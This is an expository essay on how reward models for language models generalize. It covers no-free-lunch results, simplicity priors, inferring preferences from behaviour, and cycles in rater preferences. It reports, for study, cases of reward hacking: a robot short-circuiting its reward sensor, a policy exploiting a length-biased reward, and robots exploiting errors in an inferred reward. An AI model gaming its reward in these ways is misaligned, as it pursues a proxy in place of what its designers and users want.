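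The loss must also be *homogeneous*, meaning that every guess has the same set of possible losses. Zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, meets this condition, but squared error does not. If raters gave scores of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, always guessing 1 would give an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 would give 5/3. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that learners can differ a priori under losses like squared error, but that each learner still does only as well, on average, as a randomized version of itself. The advantage comes from guessing cautiously, not from using the data. The theorem therefore applies more directly to a reward model's choices between responses than to its numerical scores.

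### Counting targets in the toy example

The four kinds of response (correct or incorrect, long or short) allow six kinds of comparison. The raters labelled only one of them, correct long against incorrect short. Either response could be preferred in each of the other five, so $2^5=32$ targets are consistent with the labels.

A reward model that learned correctness, $C$, and one that learned length, $L$, disagree about whether the correct short response is better than the incorrect long one. When two responses are equally long, $C$ picks the correct one and $L$ gives a tie. When they are equally correct, $L$ picks the longer one and $C$ gives a tie. If a tie counts as half an error, both models average 2.5 errors over the 32 targets. $C$ makes fewer errors on 12 targets, $L$ makes fewer on another 12, and they make the same number on the remaining 8.

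Some of these targets are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so no score could produce them. Suppose the designers' objective ranks the four kinds from best to worst without ties. Twelve such rankings put correct long above incorrect short. Restricting the targets to these rankings lowers both models' average to about 2.2 errors, because a response that has won one comparison is more likely to win others. But $C$ does better on 6 of the 12 rankings and $L$ on the other 6, because swapping correct short and incorrect long in any ranking that favours $C$ gives one that favours $L$.

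The objective in this count is far from random, but that isn't enough to choose between the two models. Choosing requires a prior that treats correctness and length differently, such as the belief that people who ask factual questions want true answers.

### Choosing a reward model by held-out accuracy

Developers often train several reward models and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. *Cross-validation* does this systematically. It holds out part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the held-out part. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the one with the most errors. Both rules turn a training set into a hypothesis, so both are learners, and by the theorem they have the same average error.

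In Wolpert's example, one candidate rule always predicts the label that was more common in the training data, and the other always predicts the less common label. If the target gives every input the same label, cross-validation picks the majority rule and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the other rule and is always wrong. The theorem implies that anti-cross-validation must do better than chance under some other prior. Cross-validation must then do worse than chance under that prior, because the two rules always predict opposite labels.

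Wolpert argues that preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation amounts to a bias towards some $P(f)$ that is very hard to write down, though he finds it hard to imagine a scientist without that preference. Researchers argue about whether to favour smooth functions or simple ones, but they don't dispute the prior implicit in held-out testing. Picking the reward model with the best held-out accuracy also relies on this prior.

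Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, gave numerical examples in which the theorem also applies to cross-validation. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter form of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a more general defence. Suppose all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. A developer trains $m$ candidates on half of $n$ examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other half. On average, the chosen candidate's error exceeds the best candidate's by at most $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$, whatever the target. With 100 candidate reward models and 10,000 preference pairs, this bound is about two percentage points.

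This guarantee seems to contradict the theorem. The guarantee counts errors on all inputs and the theorem counts only errors off the training set, but this difference matters little when there are many more possible inputs than examples. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and up to a million examples, the two kinds of error differ by about one in a million at most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that, under the uniform prior, every candidate is wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters whether one picks the best or the worst. When some candidates are clearly better than others, cross-validation does better.

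Wolpert objects that such guarantees fix the target and average over data sets, whereas a developer knows the data set but not the target. He is right that a conclusion from one particular data set needs a prior. But a guarantee that holds for every target also holds on average under any prior, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the stronger argument as long as all the draws come from the same distribution.

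### Comparisons that the raters never saw

For reward models, this last condition is the one most likely to fail. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, with similar prompts, responses from the same systems and the same pool of raters. Their texts are new, so they are off the training set in the theorem's sense, but they test only the kinds of comparison that this source produces.

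Held-out accuracy couldn't distinguish $C$ from $L$ in the toy example. It would hardly do better if one pair in a thousand compared a correct short response with an incorrect long one and the raters chose the correct one. $L$ would still score 99.9%, and a test on 1,000 held-out pairs would have a 37% chance of containing no such pair, in which case the two models would score the same.

Optimizing a policy on $L$ encourages long responses whether or not they are correct, so the rare comparison can become a common one. The cross-validation guarantee doesn't cover this change because it applies only to the distribution that produced the held-out pairs. Anyone who still relies on held-out accuracy must assume that a reward model matching the intended objective on the sampled comparisons also matches it on the others. This assumption is about $f$, and more held-out pairs from the same source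 can't test it.

### A universal preference for simplicity

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reject the uniform prior as misguided. If every raven so far has been black, hardly anyone thinks the next is just as likely to be white. They argue that the world is full of structure, and that a learner can exploit it without knowing what kind to expect, as long as it prefers simple explanations. They acknowledge the objection that this is circular, since expecting induction to keep working because it has worked so far is itself induction.

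They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. The *Solomonoff prior* gives each sequence of labels the total weight of all programs that produce it, where a program of length $\ell$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple functions have most of the probability.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that some learner beats chance under this prior. The proof uses the case where every training label is the same. As the problem grows, the constant function keeps a fixed share of the prior, while the shares of functions that change on the few remaining inputs shrink towards zero. A learner therefore gains by predicting the same label for those inputs. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't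 show how large the gain is.

They also prove a stronger result for a learner that adopts the simplest function consistent with its labels. If the labelled inputs are chosen at random, the learner's error rate is at most roughly twice the target's complexity in bits divided by the number of labels. For a target that takes 1,000 bits to describe, 100,000 labels bring this bound to about 2%. No computer can run this learner exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but compression programs can approximate the complexity.

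The random selection is essential. In one of their examples, the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary strings and the target is the first digit. If the learner sees labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits these labels is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings. The toy preference data have the same defect, because all the labelled pairs are of one kind.

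Wolpert answers that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then show that some learners do better under it, which the theorem allows. He is right, and Lattimore and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity is a bias. They claim only that this bias is universal, meaning it favours no kind of structure over another. So the dispute is about whether simplicity is a good prior for the problems people actually have.

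Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, provide evidence that real data often have structure that neural networks can learn. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets far below the size that random labels would need. Networks designed for images generalized even on tables of data, such as flight records, rearranged into images. The language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences that short formulas generate, and so did randomly initialized language models. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models predicted held-out labels well above chance, so preference data have structure too.

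The intended objective may not be the simplest function that fits the preference pairs. In the toy example, a program that counts words takes a few lines, but a program that checks answers needs facts about the world. The simplicity prior therefore breaks the tie between $C$ and $L$ in favour of $L$, the wrong one. Simplicity also causes problems when a learner infers rewards from people's behaviour.

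Correctness may be simple to describe for a learner that already has the relevant facts, as a pretrained base model might. Complexity does depend on the programming language, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the effect can be fairly large for small problems. But the result then depends on what the base model already represents, and the claim that this matches the designers' objective needs its own evidence. Goldblum and colleagues' argument also concerns problems that a learner handles badly, which they distinguish from test cases unlike its training data. The toy reward model fails on test cases of the second kind.

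### What carries over to reward models

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think nobody has justified the theorem's uniform prior, and they replace the theorem with a weaker statement that doesn't need it. For every rule that turns data alone into a hypothesis, there is a situation in which that rule does badly and another does well. This is enough to show that no way of training a reward model on a limited set of preference pairs can recover every objective that people might have. If training recovers the intended objective on comparisons that the labels don't determine, the learner's inductive bias must have matched that objective there.

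Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take, besides the data, a class of hypotheses that the user chooses. Such a method can be justified relative to that class, because it finds a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one there, provided the class isn't too large for the data. This gives developers of reward models little help because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede, neural networks can represent almost any function, and the optimizer selects among a vast number of parameter settings that fit the data perfectly. The network's architecture alone therefore does not reveal the bias.

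Reward learning can succeed despite the theorem, because a method can do badly on problems that nobody has and well on the ones people do have, as McDermott argued for search. The theorem also doesn't show whether a bias towards correctness or towards length is right, since that depends on what the designers want. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a particular network learns.

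## Whether a preference for simple explanations finds the intended reward

A learner that prefers simple functions can test its predictions of raters' labels against new labels, but it can't test its conclusions about what the raters want in the same way, because people's choices also reflect their mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* faces this problem directly because it infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone does not narrow down the reward at all. They also argue that adding Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not solve the problem.

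### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, both hidden. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The planner accounts for all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

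*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This behavior could come from a student who wants to finish on time but underestimates how long writing takes, or from one who enjoys long nights of writing and plans perfectly. An assistant that inferred the second explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

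More observation does not, in general, identify a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They then prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. For $\pi$, this can be a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

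This ambiguity is worse than the kinds researchers already knew about. Some of those are harmless, like the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, and others disappear if one observes a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Here the agent may be irrational in any way, so observing it in more environments does not help.

### How much an assistant can lose

A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much true reward this ambiguity can cause a system to lose. The system observes rewards through a channel that may distort them. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The system's *regret* is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. If the true reward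 and the distortion can be any functions, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The true reward in the mirror world is $1-R$, for rewards between 0 and 1, and the distortion differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The system therefore acts the same way in both worlds. Suppose it acts for 100 steps in a world where the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. If the system earns 70, its regret is 20. In the mirror world it earns 30 while the best policy earns 90, so its regret is 60. Whatever the system earns, the two regrets add up to 80, the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one is 40 or more.

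Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same argument to behaviour. Whatever a person does is compatible with both $R$ and $-R$, so no policy can do well on both. They call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, but their theorem guarantees only half the maximum. The theorem also covers only the worst case and doesn't give the probability that it occurs.

Everitt and colleagues consider their result unsurprising, because if every distortion is allowed, the observed reward need not have any connection to the true reward. They then assume that some states are known to be free of distortion and that only a limited number of the others are distorted. Even then, a system that reasons about possible distortion and tries to correct for it can come close to the maximum regret. Richer data, such as information about a state that does not come from the state itself, can sometimes remove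 the problem.

### Three explanations that are nearly as simple as possible

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$ and find three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure. This weakens the hope that a simplicity prior would reject the constant planner as contrived. The hope is natural because a preference for simplicity often lets learners avoid no-free-lunch results, as Lattimore and Hutter showed for predicting labels.

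| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What maximizing this reward means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Every action is equally good |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Doubly negated | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Do anything except what the person does |

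All three reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. To see why they are simple, note that any compatible pair already contains a program for the behaviour, namely "apply $p$ to $R$". No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Each pair in the table consists of a program for $\pi$ plus a short wrapper, such as an instruction to ignore the input or to return 1 when the action matches. If the wrappers add at most $c$ bits, then

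$$K(\text{indifferent pair}) \;\le\; \min_{(p,R)\,:\,p(R)=\pi} K(p,R) + c,$$

and the same holds for the other two.

A similar argument applies to the true explanation $(p,R)$ and its opposite. Define $-p$ as the planner that negates the reward it receives and then applies $p$. The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$ because the two negations cancel, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. The explanation that a person pursues $R$ with ordinary human failings is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the person wants the opposite and fails at it in exactly the corresponding way. An assistant that picked the second explanation would work against the person.

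Other definitions of simplicity do not remove the problem. If the measure adds the program's running time to its length, the indifferent pair is still almost as simple as the behaviour, because its planner ignores the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a new pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half.

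### What is proved and what is conjectured

The compatibility theorem and the regret bound don't depend on the choice of programming language, but the claims about simplicity do, because Kolmogorov complexity does. A language could be designed so that the program for the true pair is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair is very long. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their simplicity results to "reasonable" languages, which can express the wrappers and the double negation in at most $c$ bits, for some intuitively small $c$. Most real programming languages would qualify, though "intuitively small" has no mathematical definition.

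Small differences in length can also matter, since under the Solomonoff prior a wrapper of 20 bits makes an explanation about a million times less probable. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour applied the true planner to the true reward, the three absurd pairs would each require that program plus a wrapper, so the true pair would be more probable under the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the true pair is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They call this an informal conjecture. They cannot prove it without a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation of human behaviour, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

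They give three reasons to believe it. First, the true pair must specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and may change their minds, so the true pair includes information about who is judging. Third, after thousands of years of interest in human rationality, nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

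These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be complex *relative to* the behaviour, which is also complex and already includes the effects of every bias. By analogy, one could explain the history of the universe by initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing. Physicists have not finished their search for the true laws either, yet few doubt that simplicity is a good guide to them.

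The best defence of the conjecture is that the true pair determines how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which behaviour alone does not. In the indifferent and greedy explanations the person never falls short, and in the doubly negated one the person always does. The true pair must therefore be longer than these explanations, unless a short program can compute the true shortfalls from behaviour alone. The physics analogy is also weaker than it looks, because different divisions into laws and initial conditions can give the same predictions, while different divisions into planner and reward lead an assistant to act differently.

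The conjecture remains open, but the problem posed by the doubly negated version of the true pair does not depend on it. An instruction to take the lowest value is as short as one to take the highest, so a simplicity prior is almost no help in determining whether a person wants $R$ or $-R$.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. The theorems apply to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like *normative assumptions*. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

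They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and believe from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same choice. Looking at how Alice reaches her decision could distinguish them, since one calculation uses the cards and the other uses Bob's manner. But this works only if the observer knows what each quantity in Alice's head represents. In practice, the observer would watch her play other hands, which also relies on normative assumptions.

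A weak assumption may be enough to find the intended reward. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to model the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the observed behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following it.

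| Assumption about the simulated person | Average share of maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Chooses better actions with higher probability | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, with true rewards given for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, initially trained to be optimal, then learned together with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, learned together with the rewards from a random start | 2.6% |

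The last row is an example of the theorem in a trained network. The version that did not assume people are nearly rational inferred almost useless rewards. Yet on new grids it predicted the actions of a perfectly rational person with 72.4% accuracy, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Choosing the version that better predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the almost useless rewards.

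Shah and colleagues are cautious about their positive results because a neural network is only an approximate planner. With an exact planner and a perfectly rational person, inference recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, against about 87% for the learned planners. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their detailed figures support this only for the people without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96% and the learner with known rewards 87%. With noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48% and the learner 92%. All the people were simulated, and each was assumed to plan the same way on every task.

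Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, improved on these results by dropping the planner and training a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it could map new behaviour directly to a reward. The network came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person in Shah and colleagues' test. It also learned from gestures. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the demonstrations showed only reaching towards the goal, but robots trained on the inferred rewards still learned to move the object towards it. On a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the goal and 1 means reaching it, they scored 0.82, against 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward.

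Their method moves the normative assumption into the data set, because somebody must supply the correct rewards for the training examples. A programmer knows these rewards in a simulation, but for people they are what we are trying to find. The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. When the labelled states did not cover the regions a robot later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had errors that the robot could exploit.

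Most methods assume a particular form for people's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), for example, allows each demonstrator a bias in their reward and some randomness in their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that any such model will be wrong in practice, since building an accurate one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. It therefore matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, where actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

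### Whether comparisons avoid the problem

Reward models for language models usually learn from raters' comparisons rather than from how people behave in everyday life. This is an improvement because a rater comparing two finished responses doesn't need to plan ahead, so procrastination and short-sightedness matter less, and because the rater knows the task is to pick the better response.

But a comparison is still behaviour, and inferring a reward from it requires a model of how the two are related. Here that is the Bradley–Terry model, which is therefore the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. It assumes that raters choose the better response more often than the worse one, which rules out the explanation in which both the planner and the reward are negated. This assumption is normative, but few people would dispute it for most questions.

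The model also assumes that raters make no systematic errors. Suppose raters pick responses according to the intended score $r$ plus a bias $b$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\,[r(y_1)+b(y_1)]-[r(y_2)+b(y_2)]\,\big).$$

The labels depend only on the sum $r+b$ of the intended reward and the rater bias. In the toy case of correct and long answers, suppose correctness adds 2 to the intended reward and length adds nothing, but raters' bias adds 3 for long answers. Raters will then choose an incorrect long answer over a correct short one 73% of the time. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of every kind would reproduce this preference and have the highest possible held-out accuracy.

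In the original toy example, collecting the missing comparison would have solved the problem. Here, more comparisons cannot help, because unbiased raters who sincerely value length at 3 would give the same labels. Deciding between the two explanations requires a judgement about which considerations ought to count.

Developers can supply some of that judgement by having experts carefully check a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with those of the ordinary raters. This resembles the experiment in which Shah and colleagues gave their learner the true rewards for some tasks. The comparison shows the raters' bias on the sampled answers. Correcting for it elsewhere assumes that raters make the same kinds of mistake on other questions, and that the experts are right.

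Statements about preferences can help in the same way. Someone who says "I wish I had exercised instead of watching television" gives evidence against the indifferent and greedy explanations. Talking is also behaviour, so treating the statement as sincere and accurate is a further normative assumption, though one most people would readily accept.

### Whether the intended objective is simple

How much help a preference for simplicity needs depends on how complex the intended objective is. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* argues that it is so complex that an AI system whose goals were fixed in advance, with no further information from people, would need a large amount of data in its specification to act acceptably. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure.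 These do not seem to reduce to each other. For example, a little more freedom may make people happier, but a system that pursued only happiness might achieve more of it by fixing every brain at maximum happiness.

Yudkowsky claims that human values consist of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them all, and that they are *fragile*, meaning that a small error in specifying them can destroy most of the value. A system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of that life's value, for instance if the missing 50 bytes said that someone has to be conscious to experience it. He contrasts learning values with learning facts, where a few general principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that match the evidence, apply to almost any question. A system that learned to get facts right in one area would probably get them right in others,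 but moral competence on familiar problems might not extend to unfamiliar ones.

His argument that no simple principle will work rests partly on counting. Fewer than one in $10^{23}$ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even 10 bytes. This is correct for strings picked at random, but evolution and culture did not pick human values at random, so the argument is open to the objection McDermott made to the no-free-lunch theorems. The many failed attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as pleasure, are better evidence for his conclusion.

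Complexity alone may not be a great obstacle to learning from data. By Lattimore and Hutter's bound, learning a 1,000-byte target with an error rate of roughly 1% takes about 1.6 million randomly chosen labels, which is a lot but not impossible. Fragility is more worrying, because the remaining errors might fall on the cases that matter most. Yudkowsky points out that labelled examples may never include the distinctions that some parts of the definition depend on, like the missing comparison in the toy example.

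One of the two main arguments for the opposing view is based on the brain. The genome has limited room for hard-coded values, so the innate reward that shapes a child's learning may be quite simple, perhaps a few hundred lines of code for the parts related to compassion and social norms. Adults still end up with complicated values because they learn them from experience and culture. If a simple reward signal plus ordinary data can produce human values, designing a suitable signal might be fairly easy.

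This argument doesn't explain how to choose among equally simple rewards. The chess program AlphaZero learns an extremely detailed sense of which positions are good from a reward that is about as simple as possible (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw). Reversing the sign would leave the reward just as simple but produce an entirely different sense of what is good. A short specification is useful only to someone who knows which one to write, and nobody has yet written down the one for humans. An innate reward that works for a child among other people might also have different effects in a system that learns in a very different way.

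The other argument, which is more relevant to reward models, concerns concepts that a pretrained model already has. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that a society's values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in the society understands them and children learn them within a few years. People also discuss their values constantly, which gives a language model plenty of text to learn from, and judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Pope and Belrose estimate a 1% risk that AI causes human extinction. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that an AI system will easily predict what people want, but argues that its own goals could still differ from what people want in new circumstances. It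 compares this to evolution, since people can work out what would maximize their number of descendants but want ice cream and birth control.

This reply is about the goals of an AI system that acts, whereas a reward model only has to score outputs. If a base model can already predict what people would want on reflection, a few labels might be enough to pick out that concept, as Leike and colleagues hoped.

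But the base model has probably also learned many similar concepts from the same text, such as what experts consider correct, what sounds authoritative, what a hurried rater would approve of, and what flatters the reader. Each of these may be as easy to specify as the intended objective. In the example where length impresses raters by 3, "what raters tend to choose" fits the labels better than "what is correct", so training would favor the wrong concept in a learner that has both.

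## How the scalar score and the comparison loss shape generalization

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters make no systematic errors, that one number per response is enough to describe what people prefer, and that a fixed formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. The last two assumptions are part of a reward model's inductive bias because they determine how labels on some pairs affect predictions about others. If a reward model scores response A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, it must score A 2 points above C, even if no one has compared A with C.

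### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose one third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. No scalar score can match the majority preferences, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A.

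No scalar score can fit the win rates of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to a score lead of $\log 2\approx0.69$. The leads around any loop must add up to zero, since $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$, but here they add up to $3\log 2\approx2.08$. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this sum to bound how badly any score must fit. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts a 50% win rate for each pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a model that predicts the true win rates, and more data would not close this gap.

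A score can also rank responses correctly and still get the win rates wrong. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If A actually beats C 75% of the time, no scores reproduce all three rates, but the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without exact ties, some score agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The paper also shows that any set of responses with a longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

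### How common cycles are

Three raters who each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random can do so in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues got a similar figure, about 6%, by simulating random mixtures of the six rankings in a population. More responses mean more triples. Ten responses form 120 triples, so three random raters produce 6.7 cyclic triples on average, and with 100 responses the average is about 9,000. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three raters and $n$ responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

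$$1-c_1e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The result holds when all rankings are equally likely. It also holds when each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits as $n$ grows.

They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately. This is right if accuracy means agreeing with every majority, but it doesn't show how large the errors are. With three random raters, about 94% of triples of responses contain no cycle, regardless of the total number of responses. The assumptions also make cycles likely. Raters who pick rankings at random have no shared objective for a reward model to learn, and because the weights are bounded, even the worst response is only a fixed factor less likely to be picked than the best.

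There is less evidence about real comparisons. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test for language models, but these were cycles in comparisons of models, with metrics such as accuracy and running time as the voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, much like the three groups of raters above.

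*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model that can represent cycles. The model gives each response a vector as well as a score, and compares two responses by adding the difference in their scores to a term that depends on the angle from one vector to the other. Three responses whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle can then beat one another in a loop. With vectors alone, the model could not represent a response that is better than all three, because no fourth vector in two dimensions can beat them all. With the small base model Gemma-2B-it, the combined model improved on a Bradley–Terry model by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. This suggests that assuming a single score reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on that kind of test.

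The effect of a cycle also depends on which responses the network represents differently. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss over a model that predicts the true win rates into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same, and the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no score fits. A more detailed representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles.

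If the network cannot distinguish A from C in the example above, the win rates it can represent average out to one half, so the cycle disappears and the excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is all embedding loss. If the network distinguishes all three responses, the excess loss is the same, but it is all agreement cost. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with representations of intermediate detail. An ideal scoring layer could ignore any extra detail, so the higher loss of the most detailed representations probably comes from limited data or imperfect training.

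### What a single score gains

When a true score exists, assuming one makes labels go further. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with $K$ responses to one prompt and $n$ labels for every pair. One estimator makes no assumption about scores and simply uses each pair's observed win rate. Another gives each response a score based on its average win rate against all the others, and predicts each pair from the difference. Suppose the true win rates are $\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all pairs is at most

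$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}\;\;\text{without scores, and}\;\;\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\;\;\text{with them.}$$

For 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio between them grows roughly as $\sqrt K$. Scores do better because each response's score uses the labels from all 99 of its comparisons, whereas the estimate for a single pair uses only that pair's 100 labels.

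Formenti and colleagues present this argument as heuristic, and it compares upper bounds, not measured errors. It also assumes that win rates are linear in the scores, which the Bradley–Terry model does not. The estimator without scores learns nothing about one pair from another, whereas a neural network that takes both responses as input shares its weights across all pairs, so scores probably have a smaller advantage over such a network.

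If there is no true score, pooling causes errors that more labels cannot remove. In the cycle, the score-based estimate converges to 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 17 percentage points. The typical error of the observed win rate falls below that after eight labels per pair, but developers rarely collect that many for one pair, and most possible pairs have none. They therefore need some rule for extending labels from one pair to another.

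### What training recovers when the assumption is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley–Terry training finds when no score reproduces the raters' win rates. Let $\omega$ be the true win rate for a pair and $P_r$ the win rate that a score $r$ implies. The loss is then a constant plus a multiple of

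$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde P$ describes how often the data compare each pair. Training therefore finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true win rates on average, and pairs that occur more often count for more.

The mix of pairs matters little if a true score exists, because with enough data the model gets all the compared pairs right anyway. It matters a lot in the cycle. Equal numbers of all three comparisons give equal scores. If developers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, scores that fall by 0.69 from A to B and again from B to C fit the data perfectly. These scores imply that A beats C 80% of the time, whereas raters prefer C 67% of the time. As in the toy case, held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the error.

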